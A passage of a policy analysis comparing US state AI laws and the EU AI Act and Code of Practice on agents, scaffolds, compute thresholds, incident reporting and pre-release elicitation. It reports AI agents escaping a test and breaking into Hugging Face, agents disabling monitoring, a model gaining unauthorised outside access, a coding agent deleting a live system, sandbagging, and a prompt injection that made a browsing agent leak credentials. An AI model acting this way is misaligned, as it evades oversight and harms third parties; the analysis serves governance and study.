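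The requirement for injury was deliberate. The committee's analysis lists, among the late changes to SB 53, a narrowing of some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. It wouldn't cover agents that attack only the developer's own computers, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

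### Incidents outside a test, or in a customer's hands

A later event at OpenAI fits the deception category better in one respect. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations doesn't apply, and the clause protects monitoring. Someone would still have to show that the agents used deception, rather than, for example, switching off an alert because they misunderstood an instruction, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

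The category is much less useful when an agent belongs to a customer, because it covers only deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's own controls or monitoring. Suppose a bank builds an agent on a frontier model, and the agent falsifies its records so that the bank's approval system will let it move money. The agent has deceived the bank and evaded the bank's controls, so the category doesn't apply. The model's developer would have to report the incident only if it injured someone or caused a catastrophe.

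Even then, the developer's 15 days begin only when it discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the bank to tell the developer. The bank could voluntarily report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from members of the public.

New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. Neither law was in force in July, but the same break-in in 2027 would raise the same arguments there. Both states have shortened the deadline to 72 hours, so officials will hear sooner, but companies don't have to report anything more. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or a failure of safety measures, even if no one was hurt. They would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable events by rule.

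### California's suit relies on older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code, not SB 53. Section 17200 prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Because section 17200 covers "unlawful" practices,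 the state could in principle support a claim under it by showing a breach of another statute, including SB 53.

The state argues that the attack was foreseeable. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports. Pusateri added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

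Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's clauses on frameworks and false statements. To use those clauses, the state would have to show that the broken policies were part of the framework, or that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Nuisance and unfair competition law don't require 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and they don't depend on how many operations went into training a model. The state could therefore bring similar claims against a downstream builder whose agents attacked someone.

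Older laws are less useful for finding out what happened, which is the purpose of incident reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to detail all the incidents it knows about. The state alleges that its subpoenas produced mostly public information, the company's own blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

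## How does the EU AI Act deal with tools, autonomy and agents?

The EU AI Act takes more account of agents than the three state laws do. Like them, it uses training compute to identify the most capable models, but the European Commission can add other models to that category because of their autonomy or the tools they can use. The Commission does not appear to have done so yet. For models in this category, a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed treats new tools as a reason to reassess risks. These rules mostly don't cover companies that only build agents on other companies' models, but the Act's separate rules on AI systems do.

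### Compute as a presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as having systemic risk. The model can have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

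The company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", can contest that. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25, which often means before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider can argue in its notification that the model won't be among the most advanced, and should support the argument with details such as expected tool use. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out, and the duties apply while it considers the argument. The state laws have no such procedure, so a model above 10^26 counts as a frontier model under them even if it turns out to be weak.

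A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can also have high-impact capabilities, and in principle it belongs in the category as soon as it does. But a provider only has to notify the Commission if its model passes the compute threshold or results from a very large modification of a model already in the category, so the Commission would probably have to discover an unusually efficient model itself. Article 51 requires the Commission to revise the threshold and add benchmarks when technology makes that necessary. The version in force in late July 2026 still had the original threshold.

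The lower threshold matters for a company like Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under California law, but its training used five times the computation needed for the EU presumption.

### Designation for autonomy and tools

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model by decision. The list, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage, adds the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", which come under point (e) of the annex. The Commission writes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that autonomy or tool use "can be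 decisive" in a designation.

No state law has an equivalent to the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the EU threshold, and it is unremarkable as a chatbot. The developer then releases it with a command line, a browser, memory and a scaffold that lets it work for days, and it finds and exploits software flaws about as well as the best models do. The Commission could designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer's extra duties would begin when it learned of the decision. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

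It is less clear whether tools supplied by someone else count. An open-weight model has access to whatever a builder connects to it, so on a broad reading, a builder's scaffold could contribute to the model's designation. On a narrower reading, only tools that the provider supplies or trained the model to use would count. The narrower reading seems fairer to the provider, who would have to carry out the resulting duties and might never have heard of the builder. The broader reading fits the purpose of the power better, since a model and a scaffold can be just as dangerous together when different people made them. On either reading, the Commission designates a model, so designation creates no new duties for the scaffold's builder.

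The Commission has had this power since August 2025, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have designated any model for its autonomy or tools. It may not have needed to, because leading models easily exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. But without any decisions to go by, a developer just below the threshold cannot tell how much autonomy would be enough for designation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the code of practice worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, although they had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies.

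### What counts as training compute

The Commission's guidelines settle several questions that the state laws leave open. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Yes, including examples the developer discards |
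| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning | No |
| Customers' use of the finished model | No |

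For example, if a developer has a model write 100 solutions and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The provider's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

These rules are fairly clear about the two hypothetical companies that ran the same model through a million repair jobs. The one that used the jobs for reinforcement learning adds about 3.2 × 10^23 operations to the model's total. The one whose engineers read the failed attempts and rewrote the scaffold adds nothing, because the computation helped only through what the engineers learned.

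If the second company had another AI agent read the failures and rewrite the scaffold, no person would have learned anything and the exclusion would not literally apply. A regulator could then try to count the 8 × 10^22 operations used in the attempts. It would still have to show that better instructions in a scaffold are part of the *model's* capabilities, and those operations are less than 1% of the threshold.

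When a student model is distilled from a teacher, the guidelines count the computation the teacher uses to write private examples for the student, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The loophole that Curl feared in California therefore exists in the EU too, although the Commission could designate the smaller student model based on its capabilities.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice they bind the Commission.

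### When a builder becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. As a working test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications were that large in 2025 and presents the rule as one for the future.

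The builder in the worked example used 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model and put it in a scaffold. The model's original training took 4 × 10^25 operations.

amount needed to become a provider = 4 × 10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

builder's share of the original = 10^24 / (4 × 10^25) = 2.5%

The builder is far below the threshold for becoming the model's provider. But the original model was trained with four times the operations needed for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, so the company that trained it has the heaviest duties in the Act if it made the model available in Europe. Neither company has any duties under the state laws. The difference is due to the EU's lower threshold, not the scaffold.

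If the builder couldn't find or estimate the original figure, it would use a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) instead, because the original model is in the systemic-risk category. For a general-purpose model outside that category, the substitute is a third of 10^23. Airbnb would at least have a number to compare with the compute used in any fine-tuning of Qwen.

The builder's scaffold probably does not count as a modification of the model. The guidelines treat modifying a model and integrating it into a system as separate activities, either of which a company can do without the other, and adding a scaffold is integration. The Act also has other rules for the resulting system, which weakens the case for stretching the rules on models to cover it. The argument for counting the scaffold as a modification is that the one-third figure is only indicative, and a scaffold with a compute-equivalent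 gain of 5 surely makes a significant difference to what the model can do.

In one situation, though, a builder that trains nothing can become a model's provider. If a developer releases a model but clearly and unequivocally rules out its distribution and use in the EU, and a builder then puts the model in an agent and sells the agent there, the Commission considers the builder to be the model's provider. The builder would have to assess the systemic risks of a model whose training it may know almost nothing about. None of the three state laws could put a company in this position for only writing a scaffold.

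| Original training | Builder's contribution | Who has systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 10^24 of fine-tuning, plus a scaffold | Original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | Builder for its version; original developer for the original |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning | Probably nobody, though the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^25 | Scaffold only | Original developer |
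| 4 × 10^25, with the EU ruled out | Scaffold only | Builder |

The third case falls into a gap similar to one in the California law. The original developer stayed below the compute threshold. The builder's fine-tuning took the total above it, but used only 22% as much compute as the original training. The Commission could still treat the one-third rule as indicative and look at how the fine-tuning changed the model.

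### How the Code of Practice treats the software around a model

A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act states these duties in general terms, and independent experts wrote the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to describe one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

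That chapter, which Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, applies to models "and not AI systems", but scaffolds are still relevant. In its preamble, signatories recognise that they should consider the system architecture, the other software a model may become part of and the computing available at inference, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. A developer that tested a bare model with a small token budget would not be considering these factors properly, given how much more ability AISI found by raising the budget.

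Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and an assessment has to consider the versions that together create the risk. For a signatory, a model with a browser and the same model without one are therefore two versions of one model, and both are in scope. California's law, by contrast, leaves open whether an agent is a "model".

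Appendix 1.3 then lists possible sources of systemic risk. Several of them are things that training gives a model:

- operating autonomously (Appendix 1.3.1, point 5);
- planning, forecasting or strategising over long periods (point 7);
- using tools, including operating a computer through its ordinary interface (point 13).

Others depend on how somebody sets the model up, and the Code calls these "affordances and other systemic risk sources":

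- access to tools, computing power or physical systems (Appendix 1.3.3, point 1);
- the level of human oversight, including how autonomous the model is (point 4);
- interactions with other AI models and systems (point 12).

For the coding agent that fixed the leap-year bug, writing a useful test is a capability, while the code runner and the permission to work overnight are affordances. A company that removes the "allow" button changes only an affordance, but under the Code it should still consider that change.

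Signatories use the lists only to identify risks, and the Code does not forbid or cap the items on them. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each, the company defines its own levels of acceptable risk and may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. The Code therefore allows a very autonomous agent as long as its developer can justify the risk.

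Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take safety measures that are appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The seventh of its eight kinds of example covers techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. If every agent carried an identifier, a website attacked by agents could quickly find out whose they were. But signatories can choose among the examples, so a signatory that used none of these techniques would not necessarily break the Code.

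The Code also covers a company's own use of its models. It defines "use" to include use by the signatory, and counts AI models among the "insider threats" that a company has to consider in its security. An agent that tries to copy its own weights off the company's servers is one such threat.

### The same model in a new agent

Under California's law, a company that released a model in January and put the same weights in a far more autonomous product in June probably did not have to file a new report, but the Code can require an updated one. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting its risks. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples include a material change through "access to additional tools, or increase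 in inference compute", and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems.

The June product, with its new tools and longer unattended runs, fits both examples. Because the developer is making the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before the product goes on sale. Measure 7.6 is the clearest provision on scaffolds in any of the four regimes. Oddly, the Commission's answer on agents omits it but cites Measure 5.1 and the two lists in Appendix 1.3, which have less effect.

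A company still has considerable discretion because it decides whether a change is material and whether the old justification has failed. If it had assumed three-day runs with full tool access in the January report, the June product might need no update, which seems right. If it had assumed only that customers would be careful, it could claim that little had changed. The Code limits this discretion by requiring signatories to state in each report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must also send updates for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the current one.

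Signatories must also choose trigger points for lighter evaluations between full assessments. They can define these points by inference compute or affordances, as well as by training compute or elapsed time. For example, a developer could commit to retesting a model whenever the developer doubles the time the model's agents may run without supervision. California requires nothing comparable unless the company writes it into its own framework.

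When a customer builds the new agent, the model's developer must respond within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. The developer must monitor its models after release, and the Code suggests methods such as collecting feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching public forums and software repositories. Monitoring should work tolerably well for a model that customers reach over the internet, because their requests pass through the developer's computers, but it works badly for an open-weight model running on a customer's own machines. The duty to document how the model fits into AI systems also covers only what the developer knows.

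The full reports go to the AI Office. The public gets a summary only to the extent that publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU regulators therefore get much more information about a new agent than California's do, but nobody else is guaranteed to see it.

### Providers that have not signed

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. A provider that has not signed must still meet every duty in the Act, but it is not bound by the Code's wording on tools, inference compute and six-monthly updates. The Commission expects such a provider to show that it complies by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. The provider can also expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models, and for access to evaluate those models.

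A non-signatory probably could not ignore new scaffolds altogether. The Act expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously along a model's "lifecycle", which the Commission interprets as running from the start of pre-training through the model's development, sale and use. A company that assessed a model once and then gave it unrestricted access to customers' computers would struggle to show that its assessment was continuous. It could more plausibly argue that it need not finish the assessment before the new product goes on sale, since that requirement comes from the Code.

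Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid enforcement. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments a company has implemented. Companies will get a legal presumption of compliance only by following the EU's harmonised technical standards, which don't yet exist for these models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

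### Agents that escape from a test

The Act's incident rules fit the Hugging Face break-in better than California's do. A signatory of the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. The Code explicitly includes cyberattacks. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act's own requirements similarly.

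Even so, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The break-in happened shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which include restricting access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

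The AI Office used its new powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

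Whether the Act applies to these incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. One obvious reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and one of the models in the July break-in was unreleased.

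The Commission could reply that its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same run as one already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would do little to help OpenAI. If it came from a new run, OpenAI would have a reasonable argument, though the Commission could point out that the Act requires notification, and the guidelines expect risk assessment, well before a model goes on sale.

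### Rules for the company that builds the agent

The Act has no separate category for agents. In the European Commission's view, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an "AI system", since it usually has an interface. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They rely on the Act's definition of a system, which covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment, and they think the wording about adaptation includes an agent's memory. An agent built on someone else's model therefore creates separate duties for the provider of the model and the provider of the system.

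What the builder has to do depends mostly on what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine types and matched each to the laws its actions bring into play. Four of them show the pattern:

| Agent | Typical work | Main rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency |
| Customer service | Answers queries and makes refunds | Transparency; high-risk rules if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
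| Accounting | Checks invoices and starts payments | High-risk rules if it judges creditworthiness |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks job applicants | High-risk rules |

A coding agent that works unsupervised for a week can thus face lighter rules under the Act than a simple program that ranks CVs for a manager to read. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the intended purpose its provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Tools and autonomy matter only indirectly, by changing what the agent can do to people. Other EU laws may fill some of the gap. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act applies if the coding agent's work ends up in digital products.

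Some rules already apply to every builder. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that builders may need to design safeguards into agents to comply. Since 2 August 2026, builders have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and to add a machine-readable mark to generated content. 高 reports that systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to add the marks.

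The high-risk rules will require much more, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus, now part of the Act, postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a recruitment agent, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

If an agent is high-risk, its scaffold comes under direct legal scrutiny. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European standard on risk management requires companies to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. They also point out that a high-risk system needs a new assessment if it changes substantially after approval, a rule that is hard to apply to an agent that changes a little every night by rewriting its own notes. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet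 the Act's requirements.

Who enforces these rules depends on who built the agent. If one company provides both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with its own coding agent, the AI Office supervises both. If a separate company built the agent, national authorities are responsible, and many of them are not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be the contact point.

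### Does the Act work for agents in practice?

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati, who work on AI governance at the think tank The Future Society, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. Highly capable agents appeared only after the Act was drafted. Gardhouse and Oueslati find problems in five areas.

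Two of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, accuracy and a way to halt the system, are hard to apply to agents. Judging accuracy requires knowing the right answer, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and often there is no single correct answer. Halting an agent may not undo the orders it has already placed or the money it has already moved, and an agent can act faster than a person can follow.

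Gardhouse and Oueslati object that only model providers have to deal with people using agents for attacks, while the agent's builder has just general cybersecurity duties. The attacks that the Act requires builders to guard against are familiar ones, such as tampering with training data. In one incident they describe, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent browsing for its user read them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. This kind of failure happens because someone gave a model access to both a browser and a password, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

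The remaining problems are privacy and fairness. The Act's data rules are written for a fixed set of data that a company can check before launch, but an agent with memory keeps collecting information from settings its user would normally keep apart. The Act's main tool against unfair decisions is an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, which does not cover many private uses, including hiring by private employers. The assessment is also periodic, while an agent's behaviour can change from week to week.

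Most of these objections concern the high-risk rules, which cover only agents with certain purposes and will not apply before December 2027. One of the essay's own examples suggests that the classification may be the bigger problem. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A better rule on human oversight would probably not have applied, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. However, Nannini and colleagues' conclusion about drifting agents implies that the Act is too strict for some high-risk agents to comply with, at least until the technical standards exist. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish those by the end of 2026.

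Gardhouse and Oueslati's questions for model providers are more pressing, because those duties already apply. They ask what counts as a "foreseeable" integration of a model into an agent, what protection against loss of control is adequate, and who is responsible when several agents cause harm together although no single output was harmful. Measure 7.6 partly answers the first question, because a developer has to react to integrations it learns about, whether or not it foresaw them. The Code has very little on the last question. It lists collusion between AI models as a source of risk but doesn't specify what a developer should do about it. Many agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in together two months after the essay was published.

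The Commission's page on agents describes its thinking as "only preliminary at this stage", though not in reply to these critics. Nannini and colleagues quoted the phrase in April, when they found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, tool use or changes in behaviour after release. The Commission has evidently revised the page since then, because it now includes the postponed high-risk dates, but the phrase remains. The Commission promises to develop strategies for agents if needed, and has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

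## Can tests before release anticipate scaffolds built later?

Tests before release can probably predict the modest gains that a better scaffold brings to a well-trained model over a few months. They are much worse at predicting what people will do over several years with a model whose weights anyone can download, or how a model will behave as one member of a team.

Most of the duties in the state laws and the EU Code depend on a developer's own tests. If a customer later attaches a better scaffold, the developer's safeguards will be adequate only if those tests showed roughly what the model can do with it. Testers have to estimate how much ability such a scaffold could bring out, but they don't have to guess its design.

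### Elicitation and the gap it leaves

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in testing. A tester runs the model on some tasks, reads the failures, changes something and tries again. Suppose an agent fails a hacking exercise because the scaffold cut off a long file just before the line with the password. The tester raises the length limit, and the same model succeeds.

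Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, but careless elicitation can also make it look stronger. A tester who tries 40 prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns of both errors and recommends splitting the tasks. With 100 tasks, a tester might explore freely on 4, tune the prompts and settings on 74, and keep the other 22 unseen for the final score.

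That guidance doesn't cover agents because they raise further problems, such as how to design the scaffold. For those it refers evaluators to other documents, including an example protocol from METR. METR's rule of thumb is that elicitation isn't finished if another team could quickly and predictably get better results.

The difference between what a test shows a model can do and what a determined user can later get it to do is often called the elicitation gap. Part of it comes from methods that testers could have used but didn't. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings that its customers could already use. With more effort, testers would have closed that gap before anyone published a score. The rest comes from techniques that nobody has invented yet, which testers can only account for by allowing a margin in their estimates.

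### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR tried to measure the gap in March 2024, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It gave the agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game or answering research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. It varied the model version and the scaffold around it. The models are long obsolete, but this design is still useful because it separated the developer's work from an outsider's.

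| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model before OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 release, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 release, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The best one added a browser, file editing and tools for structured reasoning. At every step it also generated eight possible actions and chose the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

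OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, so outside engineering could also lower performance.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently fine-tuned the model for this kind of work. This is encouraging for testing before release, because the largest gain had already happened by then. It also means a company should test the fine-tuned model, since a test of the raw version would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do.

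The 8 points are a weak basis for anything more precise. The true gain could be zero or, if the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, while someone who had the weights could do more. Only two of the tasks involved hacking, and METR had chosen them because they were very easy. Developers had probably put less work into dangerous skills than into ordinary programming, so outsiders may have more room to improve the dangerous skills. However, METR had picked tasks of middling difficulty, where differences between agents show up most, and this may have inflated all the gains.

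### How a safety margin works

METR addressed the gap by adding a safety margin to the test result before comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards once a model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. In tests, its new model completes 6-hour tasks, and the company expects better scaffolds to double that length before it next tests the model.

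adjusted result = 6 hours × 2 = 12 hours

The model stays below the threshold, so the company can release it with its existing safeguards. If the company also expects attackers to spend more on inference than its testers did, and allows another doubling for that, the adjusted result for the same model and test score is 24 hours, and the company must add the stronger safeguards before release.

Doubling a test result to allow for later improvements can leave far too small a margin. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone raised the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A tester who used only the smaller budget and doubled the result would have predicted about 4 hours. It would have been better to test with the larger budget and keep the margin for gains that nobody can yet measure.

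In its protocol, METR avoided much of this difficulty by suggesting a very low threshold. If a model's time horizon was under one hour, METR thought a catastrophe unlikely even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Frontier models passed that threshold long ago, so developers now have to argue about the size of the margin.

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment, for under-elicitation, and for safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but the company must give the AI Office details of it. The state laws leave any margin to each company's framework. A company that picks its own threshold, test and margin has a reason to keep the margin small, since a large one can delay a profitable and perhaps harmless model.

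### Forecasting future enhancements

A forecast of how quickly scaffolds and similar techniques improve would give the margin a firmer basis. Two researchers working with SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, attempted such a forecast by extending the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023. They focused mainly on models with open or stolen weights, which other people can keep improving for years after the developer has finished.

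They estimated very rough rates of improvement, but their main conclusion was that the data were insufficient. They published the work as unfinished and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

Small errors in such a rate grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that enhancements multiply a model's effective training compute by 3 every year. After three years, the factor is 27. If the true rate is 1.5, the factor is only 3.4, and if it is 5, the factor is 125. All three rates sound reasonable for one year, but after three years the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 37.

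Nobody knew how enhancements combine, either. A scaffold with a gain of 5 and a search tool with a gain of 4 could give a combined gain of 20, or barely more than 5 if both mostly fix the same failures. The researchers wanted experiments on this, and experiments that measure gains on tests of dangerous abilities rather than on a hypothetical average task.

The newer scaffold experiments mostly compare products available at the same time, so they provide little evidence of how scaffolds improve over time. An exception is the study of 35 successive releases of a coding harness, which found no significant gain with the model held fixed. Because it followed only routine updates to one product, the near-zero rate of improvement it suggests is a weak basis for setting a margin, which mostly has to cover the rare idea that works.

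### The elicitation standard in the EU Code

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the most demanding elicitation rule of the four regimes. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model, such as adjusting its inference compute, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning it, and improving the prompts. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging).

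The appendix then sets two minimums for a developer's elicitation. It must match what the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios could achieve, and it must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use covers the products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers systems already built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

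Under the second minimum, if customers already run a rival's model unattended for three days with a browser, a developer can't test its new model only as a chat assistant on the grounds that its own product asks permission before every command. But both minimums depend on what exists at the time of the test. If someone invents a new kind of scaffold five months later, neither minimum covers it, so the developer has to rely on its safety margin and on updating its report.

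The work needed to meet the first minimum depends on the attacker a company imagines. In its rules on security, the Code describes a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code doesn't tell developers to base elicitation on this group, but the group shows what a serious attacker might look like. The AI Security Institute put the cost of a long attack run with Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $85, so €1 million would pay for more than 10,000 attempts. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for the developer's own evaluators for most risks.

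No amount of testing time fully solves the problem of models deceiving their testers. A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have detected the test even if its output never mentions it.

### What companies report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the published reports of eight companies with Appendix 3.2. Three companies described their elicitation:

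| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or repeated attempts | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking and AI self-improvement tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Scaffolds | Hacking | Used, tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deception |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons | Hacking | Hacking |
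| Improved prompts | Weapons | Used, tests not specified | Hacking and weapons |
| Versions trained not to refuse | Weapons | Used, tests not specified | None listed |

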